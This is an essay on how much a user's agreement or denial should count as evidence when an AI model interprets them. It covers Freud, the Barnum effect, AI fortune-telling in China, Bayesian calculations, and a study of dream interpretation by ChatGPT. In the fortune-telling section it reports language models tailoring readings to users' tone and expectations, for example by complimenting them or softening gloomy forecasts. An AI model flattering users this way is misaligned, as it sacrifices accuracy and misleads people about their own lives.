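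Freud's defenders have answered in several ways. *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist* (2022) argues that the Tally Argument mattered less to Freud than Grünbaum supposed, and that it is a poor argument anyway, since modern evangelists could use the same reasoning. In *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, Greenwood (2022) reads it more charitably, as a claim about what follows if the psychoanalytic explanation of a cure is correct. Presumably one consequence would be that true interpretations cure more people than false ones. Greenwood concedes that Freud never showed that these consequences hold.

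*Towards a redefinition of the suggestion issue in psychoanalysis* rejects the claim that suggestion contaminates all clinical data beyond repair, and considers techniques that analysts could use to limit it. Some support for outside tests came from defenders of psychoanalysis. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum pointed out that one of them, the philosopher Richard Wollheim, had hoped somebody would eventually devise such tests. Other defenders argue that psychoanalysis extends the way everybody explains behaviour, by wishes and beliefs, and is no less reliable. But Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that everyday explanations are often wrong, which weakens this defence.

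The reply about technique seems the most promising, because suggestion can affect one answer more than another. But the interpreter still has to show that a particular answer did not come from the interpreter's own hints. An assistant has an advantage here over an analyst who works from notes, because the full conversation is usually recorded. Anyone who reads it can see whether Ruth brought up rejection before the assistant did.

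### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

Even without pressure, people can also accept a reading because it would be true of nearly everyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a sketch that he presented as their own result. Everyone received the same sketch, which included the statements that they wanted other people to like them and tended to be critical of themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average.

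Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum, and define it as the tendency to accept a description that fits almost anyone as specially true of oneself. Forer's students may have been right that the sketch described them, but they were wrong to treat the fit as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. If an assistant tells Ruth that she is harder on herself than other people realise, she may agree, and it may be true, but the assistant could have written it without reading her message.

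*Super-Intelligence or Superstition* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with older sources of such descriptions. The 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, though the researchers had made them all up. Half the participants received positive predictions and half negative ones, and they rated them on seven-point scales.

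The estimated validity rating for a positive prediction from the AI was 5.10 among women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in the statistical model. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, and those from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, which puts the AI's at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. The positive and negative predictions were equally baseless, so participants seem to have judged their validity partly by whether the news was good. Lee (2024) discusses this as a "personal validation effect" in her thesis on the same experiment, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*.

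People who believed one of the three sources also tended to believe the others. The more someone believed in the paranormal, the more valid they found the AI's predictions. Perceived validity rose by an estimated 0.02 points for each point on a scale of paranormal belief, or 1.6 points between the lowest and highest scores in the sample. Lee and colleagues found no clear sign that reflective thinkers were harder to convince.

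Every prediction was fictitious, so the experiment could not measure how much more readily people would have accepted real ones. It also concerned investments, and people may examine a remark about their marriage or their grief more carefully. But better models would not change the result, because it did not depend on any model's ability.

### Feedback that changes what people report

A reading can change the user's view of themselves before they judge the reading, though the discussion so far has treated that view as fixed.

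In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. An on-screen gauge, the "E-meter", moved as they typed, and the researchers told participants that it showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, it responded at random to each longer word, with a slight drift in one direction. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

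Many participants tested the meter by typing cheerful or gloomy words, and still found it fairly accurate. Some made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another, who received a low score, admitted that the writing alone should have scored closer to neutral but added that it had been a hard week, as though the meter might have detected the mood behind the words. This was a small pilot, and the researchers changed the design after each of the first four participants. They relate the finding to an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that described people's personalities from their social media posts. Users in that study hesitated to correct the program even when they disagreed with it.

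*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a larger experiment, which also predates today's assistants. Its 64 participants saw feedback from a sensor that measured electrical activity in the skin. The researchers described the signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged", described it as a sign of stress, or gave no interpretation. These labels significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions, although participants described ways they had tested the system. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings. The labels may have changed what people felt, or only how they described it. Either way, if an assistant tells Ruth that she sounds stressed and she then reports feeling stressed, her report is weak evidence that the assistant was right.

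Interpretations can also change beliefs about the distant past. In a 1999 experiment by Giuliana Mazzoni, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, participants had denied having certain mildly traumatic experiences before the age of three, such as being lost for a long time. A clinician then interpreted a recent dream of each participant as a sign that they had had such an experience. Most became more confident that they had. The clinician had no evidence about their childhoods, and the interpretation itself made them more confident. This is a serious problem for Freud's claim that wrong constructions leave patients unmoved, and a reason for caution about dreamers' ratings of how accurate ChatGPT's interpretations are.

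### Fortune-telling with language models

Since early 2025, many people in China have used language models to tell fortunes. A user typically gives the model a date, time and place of birth and asks it to act as a master of a traditional system such as Bazi, which derives a person's fate from these details. The practice is useful for studying agreement because a birth chart reveals almost nothing about a person beyond their age. When users find such a reading accurate, something other than the chart must explain why.

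Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, analysed 23,340 comments about fortune-telling with the Chinese model DeepSeek on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. About 42.8% expressed belief in its accuracy and 17.8% disbelief, while most of the others were neutral or unclear. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, found more doubt in 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and a second platform, Weibo. Trust appeared in 28.42% of them, scepticism in 36.08% and distrust in 6.22%. Neither study measured how often users accept a reading, because people choose what to post, and a reading that seems strikingly accurate is more interesting to post about than one that fails.

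Readings often fit largely because of how users interpreted them. One person interviewed by Lin and colleagues took the advice "pay attention to your kidneys" to mean going to bed earlier. Li and colleagues interviewed a woman whose boyfriend asked whether he had been caught breaking traffic rules. She called DeepSeek's tarot readings on this "incredibly accurate" because they almost always matched what happened. One of them was that the police might have noticed him but were too lazy to write a ticket, which would fit any day without a ticket.

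Some successes were more specific. One commenter was amazed that DeepSeek identified a change of school in the fourth grade, and another that it had "predicted" a father's heart disease. If a model makes specific guesses for thousands of people, some will be right, and the people who received those guesses are the most likely to write about them. There were clear failures too. DeepSeek predicted that one job offer would come by 7 April, and it had not come by the 8th. Many users also complained that DeepSeek miscalculated the birth chart. Newer models may calculate it correctly, but the chart would be no more informative.

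Li and colleagues describe users who checked DeepSeek's answers by asking the same question in separate conversations, or by comparing its answer with those of Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model Doubao. These checks can expose a bad method. One user reported "three tries, three different answers", and at most one of three incompatible answers can be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence. When a user found that three models were "roughly consistent" about the user's career and wealth, the models may have learned the same traditional rules from similar texts.

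Some users repeated a question until they liked the answer. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 users and studied 1,842 online posts and interactions. One interviewee, a business owner, said that when a result was unsatisfactory, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Another sometimes asked the same question until the answer felt right. In online communities, users shared their readings, and others replied that the same thing had just happened to them.

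If users keep going until they accept something, their eventual acceptance says little about how good the assistant is. Imagine a careful user who accepts only 20% of wrong readings, and an assistant that is always wrong. If the user judges each attempt afresh, the chance of accepting at least one of five readings is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67 .$$

A reading that a user accepts after several attempts is not necessarily worse than one the same user accepts at the first attempt. Its reliability depends on the standard the user applies, and a user who stops when the answer is comforting is not selecting for truth.

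The models may also have adapted to their users. In Lin and colleagues' trials, 17 participants noticed that the model often tailored its answers to their tone and expectations, for example by complimenting them or ending a gloomy forecast on a hopeful note. This is a form of *sycophancy*, which means sacrificing accuracy or candour to tell users what they want to hear. Two participants expected or readily accepted the tailoring because it gave them confidence, while two others wanted a more neutral tone.

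The readings seldom changed what people decided to do, but sometimes changed when they did it. One participant who was close to resigning stayed on after the model advised against leaving in 2025. The advice matched worries the participant already had, so their agreement with the reading mainly reflected what they believed before asking.

### What a "yes" is worth

How much assent should raise an assistant's confidence depends on how often users accept right readings and how often they accept wrong ones. Write $p$ for the probability that a reading is right before the user answers, $r$ for the share of right readings that users accept, and $w$ for the share of wrong readings that they accept. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability after a "yes" is

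$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,w} .$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant offers 100 readings, of which 30 are right and 70 are wrong. Users accept 27 of the right ones (90%) and 56 of the wrong ones (80%). Only 27 of the 83 accepted readings are right, so a "yes" raises the probability that a reading is right from 30% to about 33%. If users accepted only 14 of the wrong readings (20%), a "yes" would raise it to about 66%. Users accept the same share of right readings in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they accept wrong ones.

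| Type of user (illustrative) | Accepts right readings | Accepts wrong readings | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Resistant | 40% | 30% | 36% | 27% |

If users accept right and wrong readings equally often, $r = w$ and a "yes" doesn't change how likely the reading is to be right. Forer's sketch came close to this. None of the experiments above measured both rates. They mostly show that people will accept baseless readings, which suggests that $w$ can be high. Estimating $w$ for a particular assistant takes a comparison such as the lineup test, in which users try to pick out their own reading from readings written for other people.

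An assistant can still make a "yes" more informative by offering a reading that many people in Ruth's position would reject, such as "you're putting it off because you'd have to ask your old manager for a reference" rather than "you sometimes doubt yourself." It can also present that reading alongside two or three rivals, without showing which it prefers, so that Ruth has to choose between them. Agreement with an unflattering reading is usually stronger evidence than agreement with a compliment, because people accept compliments more easily, though someone who is feeling very low may accept any criticism.

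However, a specific reading is less likely to be right in the first place. A long story about Ruth's childhood, her father and her fear of rejection is right only if every part of it is. If the initial probability is 5% instead of 30%, a "yes" from the discerning user raises it only to about 19%.

Freud was right that what a person adds to a "yes" may matter more than the "yes" itself. But if Ruth recalls a new memory after hearing the reading, the reading may have produced it, as Mazzoni and Loftus's experiment suggests. Evidence from before the reading is better, such as a message she sent her sister last month saying she couldn't face another rejection. The assistant can also ask before it interprets. If it asks what went through her mind when she closed the form, and she says she pictured the rejection email, the idea is her own.

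The calculation does not apply to every "yes". If Ruth agrees that she wants the job after all, she may be making a decision, in Moran's sense, rather than reporting a fact.

### What a "no" is worth

The same calculation applies when a user rejects a reading:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,(1-w)} .$$

In the first example, users reject 17 of the 100 readings, and only 3 of those are right. A "no" therefore lowers the probability that a reading is right from 30% to about 18%, while a "yes" raises it by only three points. When people agree with almost everything, their rare objections are more informative than their agreement. Freud held the opposite view, that a "no" is worth even less than a "yes".

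The formula also makes the complaint about "heads I win, tails you lose" precise. The probabilities after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how often each answer occurs, must average to the probability before the answer. In the example, 83% of 33% plus 17% of 18% comes to 30%, allowing for rounding. So if a "yes" makes a reading more probable, a "no" must make it less probable, and an interpreter who would become more confident whichever answer came is making a mistake. Freud's stated position avoids this error, because he claimed only that a "no" is compatible with a construction, not that it confirms one.

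Freud's view that a "no" is nearly worthless holds only if his patients rejected right readings almost as often as wrong ones, like the resistant user in the table, whose "no" lowers the probability only to 27%. That may be true of some people on some subjects, but to know it, Freud would have needed a way to tell which constructions were right without relying on the theory of resistance. Robinson thinks Freud was probably correct that his ideas arouse emotional resistance, but that nobody may use this to answer an objection to psychoanalysis, because it would make reasoned debate impossible.

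People seem to resist unwelcome readings. Participants in the experiment by Lee and colleagues found negative predictions much less valid than positive ones, although both were fictitious. They would probably also be reluctant to accept a negative reading that was true. Suppose users accept 50% of right but unflattering readings and 10% of wrong ones. If a reading has a 30% chance of being right, a "yes" raises that to about 68%, while a "no" lowers it only to about 19%, compared with 5% for the discerning user. If Ruth denies that she envies her sister's career, her denial is some evidence against the reading, but weaker evidence than if she had denied something harmless.

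Ruth's "no" is stronger evidence about how she feels now than about what influenced her. People can be wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were when they denied an influence on their choices.

A "no" is stronger evidence against a reading when it comes with a reason. Suppose the assistant suggests that Ruth hasn't applied for a job because she fears being turned down. If she says no and adds that the company has already told her the job is hers if she applies, her reason counts heavily against the reading, even if she sounds defensive. If she says only "no, that's not it", the assistant has learned less, but it can ask why she thinks she hasn't applied, which is more useful than asking why she won't accept its explanation.

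## Whether a dream reading can be right or wrong

If the assistant tells Ruth that the train in her dreams is the job and she says no, what she has denied depends on what the assistant meant. It may have meant that worry about the application shaped the dream, that the dream contains a message she hasn't understood, or only that the comparison might help her think. People who discuss what dreams mean often fail to separate such claims, although evidence for one may not support another.

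| Claim | In Ruth's case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The dream has a cause | Something in her brain, her body or her surroundings produced it | Little could refute the general claim, but a particular cause could fail a test in a sleep laboratory |
| The dream reflects waking concerns | She dreams of missing a train because the application worries her | She had the same dream just as often before she heard of the job |
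| The dream has a hidden message | The train stands for something she does not consciously know | Hard to say, unless a theory names the message in advance |
| The dream is useful to think about | Talking about the train helps her decide what to do | She gains no more from it than from talking about something else |

Hardly anyone disputes that dreams have causes. *Dream engineering* reviews ways to influence dreams by stimulating a sleeper's senses. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Freud mocked the layman who puts dreams down to indigestion or an awkward sleeping position and considers them explained. He had a point, because a cause need not reveal anything about the dreamer. If a goods train passes Ruth's house at four every morning, the noise might explain why she dreams of trains, but she would learn nothing about the job from it.

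### Four theories of dreaming

Freud thought that a dream fulfils a wish, often one that the dreamer would find threatening when awake. Roesler (2025) explains in *Jung's Theory of Dreaming* that Freud believed the mind disguises such a wish so that the sleeper can stay asleep. The dreamer remembers the *manifest content*, and the interpreter has to work back from it to the *latent content*, the thoughts behind the disguise. Freud held that this normally requires the dreamer's associations. But in *The Material and Sources of Dreams*, he also discussed typical dreams, which almost everyone has had in the same form and which people assume mean the same thing for every dreamer. Elsewhere he considered whether symbols might have fixed meanings, like the signs in shorthand.

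Carl Jung called the dream a "spontaneous self-portrayal, in symbolic form" of the situation in the unconscious, and he rejected the idea that it disguises its meaning. An interpreter working on what Jung called the *subjective level* treats every figure in the dream as part of the dreamer's personality. Jung also thought that dreams *compensate* by bringing up what the dreamer's conscious attitude leaves out.

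According to the *activation-synthesis* theory, which the psychiatrist Allan Hobson published with Robert McCarley in 1977, the brainstem sends irregular signals to the higher parts of the brain during REM sleep, the stage in which people most often have vivid dreams. The higher parts then make the best story they can from these signals. On this account, dreams are strange because the signals are poor, so we need not assume that they disguise a hidden meaning. Hobson still thought dreams could be meaningful, because the brain makes the story from the dreamer's own memories and feelings, but he thought any meaning was on the surface.

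According to the *continuity hypothesis*, dreams carry on the concerns of waking life. *Quantitative–Qualitative Assessment of Dream Reports in Schizophrenia* quotes an early formulation, in which "the world of dreaming and the world of waking are one". Two of its best-known proponents, the psychologists G. William Domhoff and Michael Schredl, differ over what continues. Domhoff emphasises a person's thoughts and preoccupations, while Schredl also includes everyday activities and experiences. If Ruth takes a train to work every day, Schredl's version could explain the train in her dream without reference to the application.

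### What the tests found

The continuity hypothesis has the best support of the four, though mostly as a claim about many dreams taken together. *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams* (Elce, Bontempi et al., 2026) compared 1,687 dream reports from 207 Italian adults with 1,679 reports of the same people's waking experiences. Three language models rated each report on 16 features, such as bizarreness and emotional intensity, and their ratings agreed well with trained people's. A separate group of 80 had kept dream diaries in spring 2020, as Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown was ending. Their dreams were more emotionally intense, and contained more references to limits on what the dreamer could do, than dreams from the main sample after restrictions eased. References to healthcare, which dominated the news, were not significantly more common. Because the two groups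 were different people, the comparison cannot establish that the lockdown changed anyone's dreams.

Elce and colleagues also found that dreams were much more bizarre than waking life, gave the dreamer less control over events, and scored about half a standard deviation higher on references to limitations. So people often run into obstacles in dreams, whatever they are worried about, and a missed train is fairly weak evidence of any particular worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of people who dread a decision dream of missing a train in a given month, compared with 10% of people who do not. If the assistant thought there was a 40% chance that Ruth dreaded the application, the dream should raise that only to 50%.

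Other findings suggest similar caution about single dreams. *Sustaining transformations in psychoanalysis* cites evidence that up to 70% of dreams contain some trace of recent waking life, and that dreams late in the night draw on events from five to seven days earlier. But in eleven group sessions spent looking for such traces, participants found waking sources for only 14% of the text of their dream reports. *Predicting the affective tone of everyday dreams* describes mixed results from attempts to explain why dreams are more unpleasant on some nights than on others. *Individual and Situational Predictors of Threatening Dream Content During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* adds that lasting traits seem to affect dreams more than daily moods do, although most of the research concerns nightmares. An assistant that read a year of Ruth's dreams might therefore learn something about what occupies her,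 but it would have much less reason to be confident that Tuesday's train was about the application.

No one can directly test whether a particular dream contains a hidden message, because interpreters can reach the message only through their interpretations. But theories of hidden messages also make general claims, some of which researchers can test. Roesler found no support for the claim that particular symbols have typical meanings. For example, snakes repeatedly threatened one woman in her dreams, and her therapist diagnosed a conflict between strict morals and sexual desire, while in a young man's dreams the snake was a helper. Roesler also doubts that dreams compensate for the conscious attitude, and counts the evidence that dreams continue waking concerns against Freud's idea that they disguise their meaning. A Freudian could reply that dreams show acceptable worries on the surface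 and conceal the rest, but then it is hard to see what sort of dream would count against the theory.

Roesler does claim support for Jung's other idea, that a dream portrays the state of the dreamer's mind. Roesler's team treated each dream as a short story about a problem and coded how actively the dreamer, as a figure in the dream, dealt with it. Their material included 150 case reports from the archive of a Jung institute. In treatments the therapists considered successful, patients became more active in their dreams over time. A series of 208 dreams from someone who had never had therapy showed no such change. The therapists were trainees writing up their own cases, and they presumably chose which dreams to include, so their view of a patient's progress may have affected both which dreams they reported and whether they called the treatment successful. The result also fits the continuity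 hypothesis, since people who cope better in waking life may cope better in their dreams.

Hobson's theory fits poorly with the brain evidence. According to *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, people who lose their dreams typically have damage to the front of the brain rather than to the brainstem areas that control REM sleep. *Science posts & publications* (2026), on DreamsID, the website of the dream researcher Mark Blagrove and the artist Julia Lockheart, summarises a study of 52 patients with head injuries. About 35% said they never dreamed, compared with about 7% of the general population. The researchers could not tell whether the injuries had stopped the dreams or only the memory of them. Even if signals from the brainstem set off Ruth's dream, the train and the feeling of missing it would have come from her own mind, so Hobson's theory is compatible with continuity.

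Researchers can more easily study whether thinking about dreams helps. In *Insight From the Consideration of REM Dreams, Non-REM Dreams, and Daydreams*, participants reported more insight after discussing their dreams than their daydreams. The psychologist Clara Hill and colleagues found in 1993 that people gained more insight from their own dream than from treating someone else's dream as their own. This suggests the dream contributes something, and that people do not simply project their concerns onto whatever story they are given. But people who believe their dreams are meaningful may work harder to understand their own. A dream could also help Ruth without carrying a message, as a novel might.

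### Who has authority over a dream

The psychiatrist Montague Ullman developed a way for groups without a therapist to discuss dreams. It separates what other people imagine from what the dreamer knows.

1. A volunteer tells a recent dream, and the others ask questions only to get the details clear.
2. The others treat the dream as their own. They describe what they would feel in it and what its images might stand for, while the dreamer listens.
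3. The dreamer responds to whatever seemed relevant, describes recent events and worries, and adds associations to parts of the dream. The others can ask questions, which the dreamer need not answer.
4. In the stage that Ullman called *orchestration*, the group compares the dream with what the dreamer has told them and suggests connections. The dreamer can accept or reject these.
5. The dreamer goes over the dream again alone, and can bring any further thoughts to the next meeting.

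Group members often begin their comments with "if it were my dream". Someone might tell Ruth, "If it were my dream, I'd be relieved that the train had gone." This makes no claim about Ruth, so she doesn't have to defend herself and can take up the idea if it interests her. People disagree about how strictly to insist on the phrase. In a 2012 post for the DreamStar Institute, a dreamwork teacher who had Ullman's permission to adapt the method warned colleagues against being stricter than Ullman himself. The wording guarantees little, since "If it were my dream, I'd be terrified of failure" can put as much pressure on Ruth as "you're terrified of failure". An AI assistant doesn't dream and isn't applying for a job, so it would be more honest for it to say "Some people might feel relieved".

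In a 1997 statement published in *Ethics and Confidentiality*, the International Association for the Study of Dreams (IASD) recognises the dreamer "as the decision-maker regarding the significance of the dream". It warns that approaches which assign knowledge of a dream's meanings to someone else can be misleading, incorrect and harmful. It also accepts that a dream may have several meanings and asks others to respect a dreamer's decision to stop sharing. In its *Guidelines for Ethical Dreamwork Training*, IASD wants teachers to cover people's tendency to attribute their own feelings and ideas to others.

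The principle is too strong as a claim about truth. Ruth was asleep when the goods train passed, so she has no special knowledge of what caused her dream. She knows better than anyone what she has been worrying about, but she can be wrong about whether the worry shaped the dream. If dreams do have hidden messages, the dreamer may be the last person to recognize them. Dreamers are not impartial either. The psychologists Carey Morewedge and Michael Norton reported in 2009 that people find a dream more meaningful when it agrees with what they already believe or want.

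The principle is more plausible if "significance" means the importance Ruth gives the dream in her life, because only she can decide that. Her authority is partial on whether a reading is useful. She can tell whether it gave her a new idea, but she may need weeks to find out whether acting on that idea was wise.

The principle is most defensible as a rule of conduct. A dream can bring up things that Ruth had not planned to tell anyone, and a group that presses its reading on her treats her badly even if the reading is right. An assistant can follow this rule without pretending that dreamers are never mistaken. If Ruth concludes that her dream foretells a rejection, the assistant can let her decide what the dream means to her and still tell her that dreams are no guide to an employer's decision.

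### ChatGPT as a dream interpreter

Ullman's method was also the model for an experiment with ChatGPT, reported in *Ratings of insight following dream interpretation by ChatGPT* (Blagrove, Roklicer and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people wrote down the next dream they remembered, an account of their recent life and worries, and a passage about what parts of the dream might refer to. They gave ChatGPT all three with the question "What does my dream mean?", read its answer and rated it on scales from 1 to 9.

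*Ratings of accuracy and insight following dream interpretation by ChatGPT*, a version that the journal put online in January, gives the detailed scores. The mean accuracy rating was 7.33, and 25 of the 30 participants chose 7, 8 or 9. The researchers compared the other ratings with those of 30 people who had discussed their dreams in Ullman groups for the earlier study of dreams and daydreams.

| Statement | ChatGPT | Dream groups |
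|---|---|---|
| The dream was explored thoroughly | 7.90 | 8.35 |
| I learned more about what the dream means for me | 7.40 | 8.00 |
| I learned more about issues in my waking life | 6.53 | 6.95 |
| I learned things I would not have thought of on my own | 6.47 | 7.53 |
| I made new connections between the dream and my waking life | 6.50 | 7.85 |

ChatGPT scored lower on every statement, but only the differences in the last two rows, on new ideas and connections, were statistically significant. This may be because participants had already told ChatGPT what they thought the dream referred to. It could rearrange their suggestions into an interpretation that they found accurate but learned little from. If Ruth writes that the train reminds her of the application, and the assistant replies that the train represents the application, she may well rate the reply highly. The researchers also warn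 that the Barnum effect may have raised the ratings.

The final version, published in April, drops "accuracy" from its title and has an abstract more favourable to ChatGPT. The January abstract described the interpretations as moderately accurate and as giving "some" personal insight. The April abstract describes them as thorough and "very or moderately accurate", and reports that ChatGPT did not differ from dream groups on four of the statements, including the first three in the table. With 30 people on each side, finding no significant difference does not show that the two were equally good. The researchers separately tested whether ChatGPT and an earlier set of groups were equivalent on a combined measure of personal insight, and the test did not show that they were.

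According to both abstracts, the overall score for exploration and insight was significantly lower than in earlier studies of groups and therapists. In the January version's figures, the difference was significant for groups but fell just short of the usual threshold for therapists (*p* = 0.056).

Participants were not randomly assigned to ChatGPT or a group. The comparison scores came from other people in other studies, so the differences may partly reflect who took part. Participants also had only one exchange with ChatGPT, which may have put it at a disadvantage because it could not ask questions or respond to objections, as Ullman's groups do. Most participants who reported their model named GPT-4o, and the rest named its smaller version or o1. These models are now old, so the scores may not hold for current ones. Some of the benefit may also have come from writing about the dream rather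 than from ChatGPT's reply.

The researchers excluded people who reported a trauma, for ethical reasons. These people may be more prone to nightmares and more easily harmed by a careless interpretation, so the high ratings are not evidence that the practice is safe for them. The researchers point out that ChatGPT cannot see a user crying. The therapist Leslie Ellis, whom Bulkeley quotes in *The Uses of AI for Interpreting Dreams*, objects that a group or therapist does much more than interpret a dream correctly, such as noticing what changes when someone names an emotion aloud.

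### Three readings of Ruth's dream

Something caused Ruth's dream, but her message doesn't show what. The application is a plausible source, because she has put it off three times and it seems to be on her mind. Her mentioning the two together adds little evidence, since she may have connected them herself before she wrote. There is no good evidence that the train has a hidden meaning, and Ruth can find out whether thinking about it helps only by trying. An assistant could tell her all this, or it could just give her a reading, which would depend on the theory of dreams it used.

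Even two Freudian readings of the same dream can conflict. Freud's standard explanation for dreams of missing a train was that they console the dreamer. He took departure as a symbol of death, so a dreamer who misses the train does not die. A Freudian who worked from Ruth's associations might instead conclude that she secretly wants to avoid the job, and that the dream grants her wish by letting the train leave.

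A Jungian might treat the train and the guard who closes its doors as parts of Ruth. If she thinks of herself as someone who always gives up, the dream could compensate by showing her still running for the train. In Roesler's classification, missing a train belongs with dreams in which the dreamer has a plan but no means of carrying it out. These rank above dreams of helpless flight in how actively the dreamer copes. But the classification came from whole series of dreams that patients had in therapy, so it offers little support for conclusions about Ruth from one message.

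An interpreter who accepts the continuity hypothesis would ask what had been on Ruth's mind and what she had done that week. The dream might come from the deadline, from the friend who moved away in spring, or from a morning when she nearly missed the 8:15. Her diary could make one of these explanations more likely than the others.

A Jungian interpreter looks in the dream for what is missing from Ruth's view of herself, while a continuity interpreter expects to find the same view again. Someone who switches freely between the two approaches can explain any dream. They can say the dream continues Ruth's discouragement if she misses the train, or compensates for it if she catches it.

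Suppose the assistant simply tells Ruth, "The train is the part of you that wants to move on." She cannot tell from this that the reading assumes Jung's approach, that another theory would give a different answer, or that the continuity hypothesis has better evidence. She also does not know what could count against the reading. The assistant could avoid this by saying that dreams often draw on recent worries and that the application may be one of them, then asking what else happened that week. If she wants a Jungian reading, the assistant can give her one and label it as Jungian. In *Dreaming with AI* (Sheldon, 2023), ChatGPT produced both Freudian and Jungian analyses on request.

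Some dream apps let the user choose how a dream is interpreted. Bulkeley, a dream researcher who helps to run the dream-journal app Elsewhere, reports that it offers ten modes of interpretation, including Jungian, biblical and astrological ones. He argues that seeing several views can help people to trust their own judgment. In an interview for The Week's *AI can interpret dreams but it is not an infallible oracle*, he said that an interpretation should always be phrased as an open question, so that the dreamer can accept or reject it.

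This policy preserves the dreamer's authority, and the menu makes the choice of theory visible. But a menu that lists astrology beside psychology does not show which has any evidence behind it, and users can switch modes until they like the answer. Phrasing a reading as a question does not make it neutral either. "Could the train be a part of you that wants to move on?" still assumes that the figures in a dream are parts of the dreamer, and Ruth can reject the suggestion without noticing that assumption.

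## Inferring why someone acted

Asking why Ruth keeps putting off the application is more ordinary than asking what her dream means, and the question is more likely to have a true answer, since something stopped her each time. But an assistant could list every reason she had for not applying and still be wrong about why she didn't, because some of those reasons may have played no part.

### Having a reason and acting on it

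The philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). On his account, a reason for an action pairs something the person favours with a belief about the action. Ruth, for example, may want to keep her evenings free and believe that the new job would fill them, which makes it reasonable for her to leave the form alone. But the University of Notre Dame's course notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quote his observation that people may do exactly what one of their reasons recommends, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Ruth may have been picturing the interview panel when she closed the form, and not thinking about her evenings at all.

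The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes *normative reasons*, which favour an action in the judgment of a well-informed, impartial observer, from *motivating reasons*, which the person takes to favour it and is guided by. If the new job pays badly, that is a normative reason not to apply, even if Ruth never noticed the salary. An assistant that reads the advertisement can easily find normative reasons and may then present the best of them as her motive, whether or not it guided her.

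Davidson thought that the reason Ruth acted on must be the one that caused her to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that nothing else could explain how someone can have many reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, reports that most philosophers came to agree, but thinks that opponents such as Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have found other ways to explain this. Capraru instead defends Davidson's conclusion by pointing out that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions and would otherwise be an enormous coincidence. An interpreter does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that a person can have a reason without acting on it.

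An observer could not tell from watching Ruth whether she closed the form to protect her evenings or because she dreaded the interview, since she would close it the same way in either case. The two explanations differ mainly in what they imply she would have done in other circumstances. If she was protecting her evenings, she would have applied for the same job with shorter hours, whereas if she dreaded the interview, she would have put that application off too. This test can fail if either concern alone would have been enough to stop her. Shorter hours would then have changed nothing, even though her evenings may have been part of why she stopped.

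Tiredness might also have stopped her without being a reason in Davidson's sense, since she may not have seen anything in favour of stopping. If the assistant asks "what was your reason?", it assumes she had one.

### Three explanations for three postponements

An assistant can still compare explanations by assigning them rough probabilities. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that exactly one of three explanations is true: Ruth fears failing, she does not want the job, or she has too much else to do. The assistant starts with 40% for fear and 30% for each of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented.

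It then has to estimate how likely Ruth would be to postpone three times under each explanation. Say the probability is 0.6 if she fears failing, 0.6 if she does not want the job and 0.5 if she is overloaded. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and divides by the total, so for fear of failure it gives

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.24}{0.57} \approx 42\% .$$

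The three postponements have raised the probability of fear from 40% to 42%, a small change because all three explanations predict them about equally well. Fear and not wanting the job make the postponements equally likely, so they are not evidence for one over the other. They seem like strong evidence because there are three of them and they are what Ruth is worried about.

Now suppose the deadline passes, the assistant asks Ruth how she felt, and she says she was relieved. People who did not want the job would often feel relieved (0.8), and people with too much to do would feel relieved about half the time (0.5). People who wanted the job but feared failing would feel relieved less often (0.3) and would more often be disappointed in themselves.

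| Explanation | At the start | After three postponements | If she was relieved | If she was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of failure | 40% | 42% | 25% | 60% |
| Not wanting the job | 30% | 32% | 49% | 13% |
| Overload | 30% | 26% | 26% | 27% |

Not wanting the job is now the most likely explanation, at about 49%. Her relief is *diagnostic evidence*, which is evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. She was nearly three times as likely to feel relieved if she did not want the job as if she feared failing.

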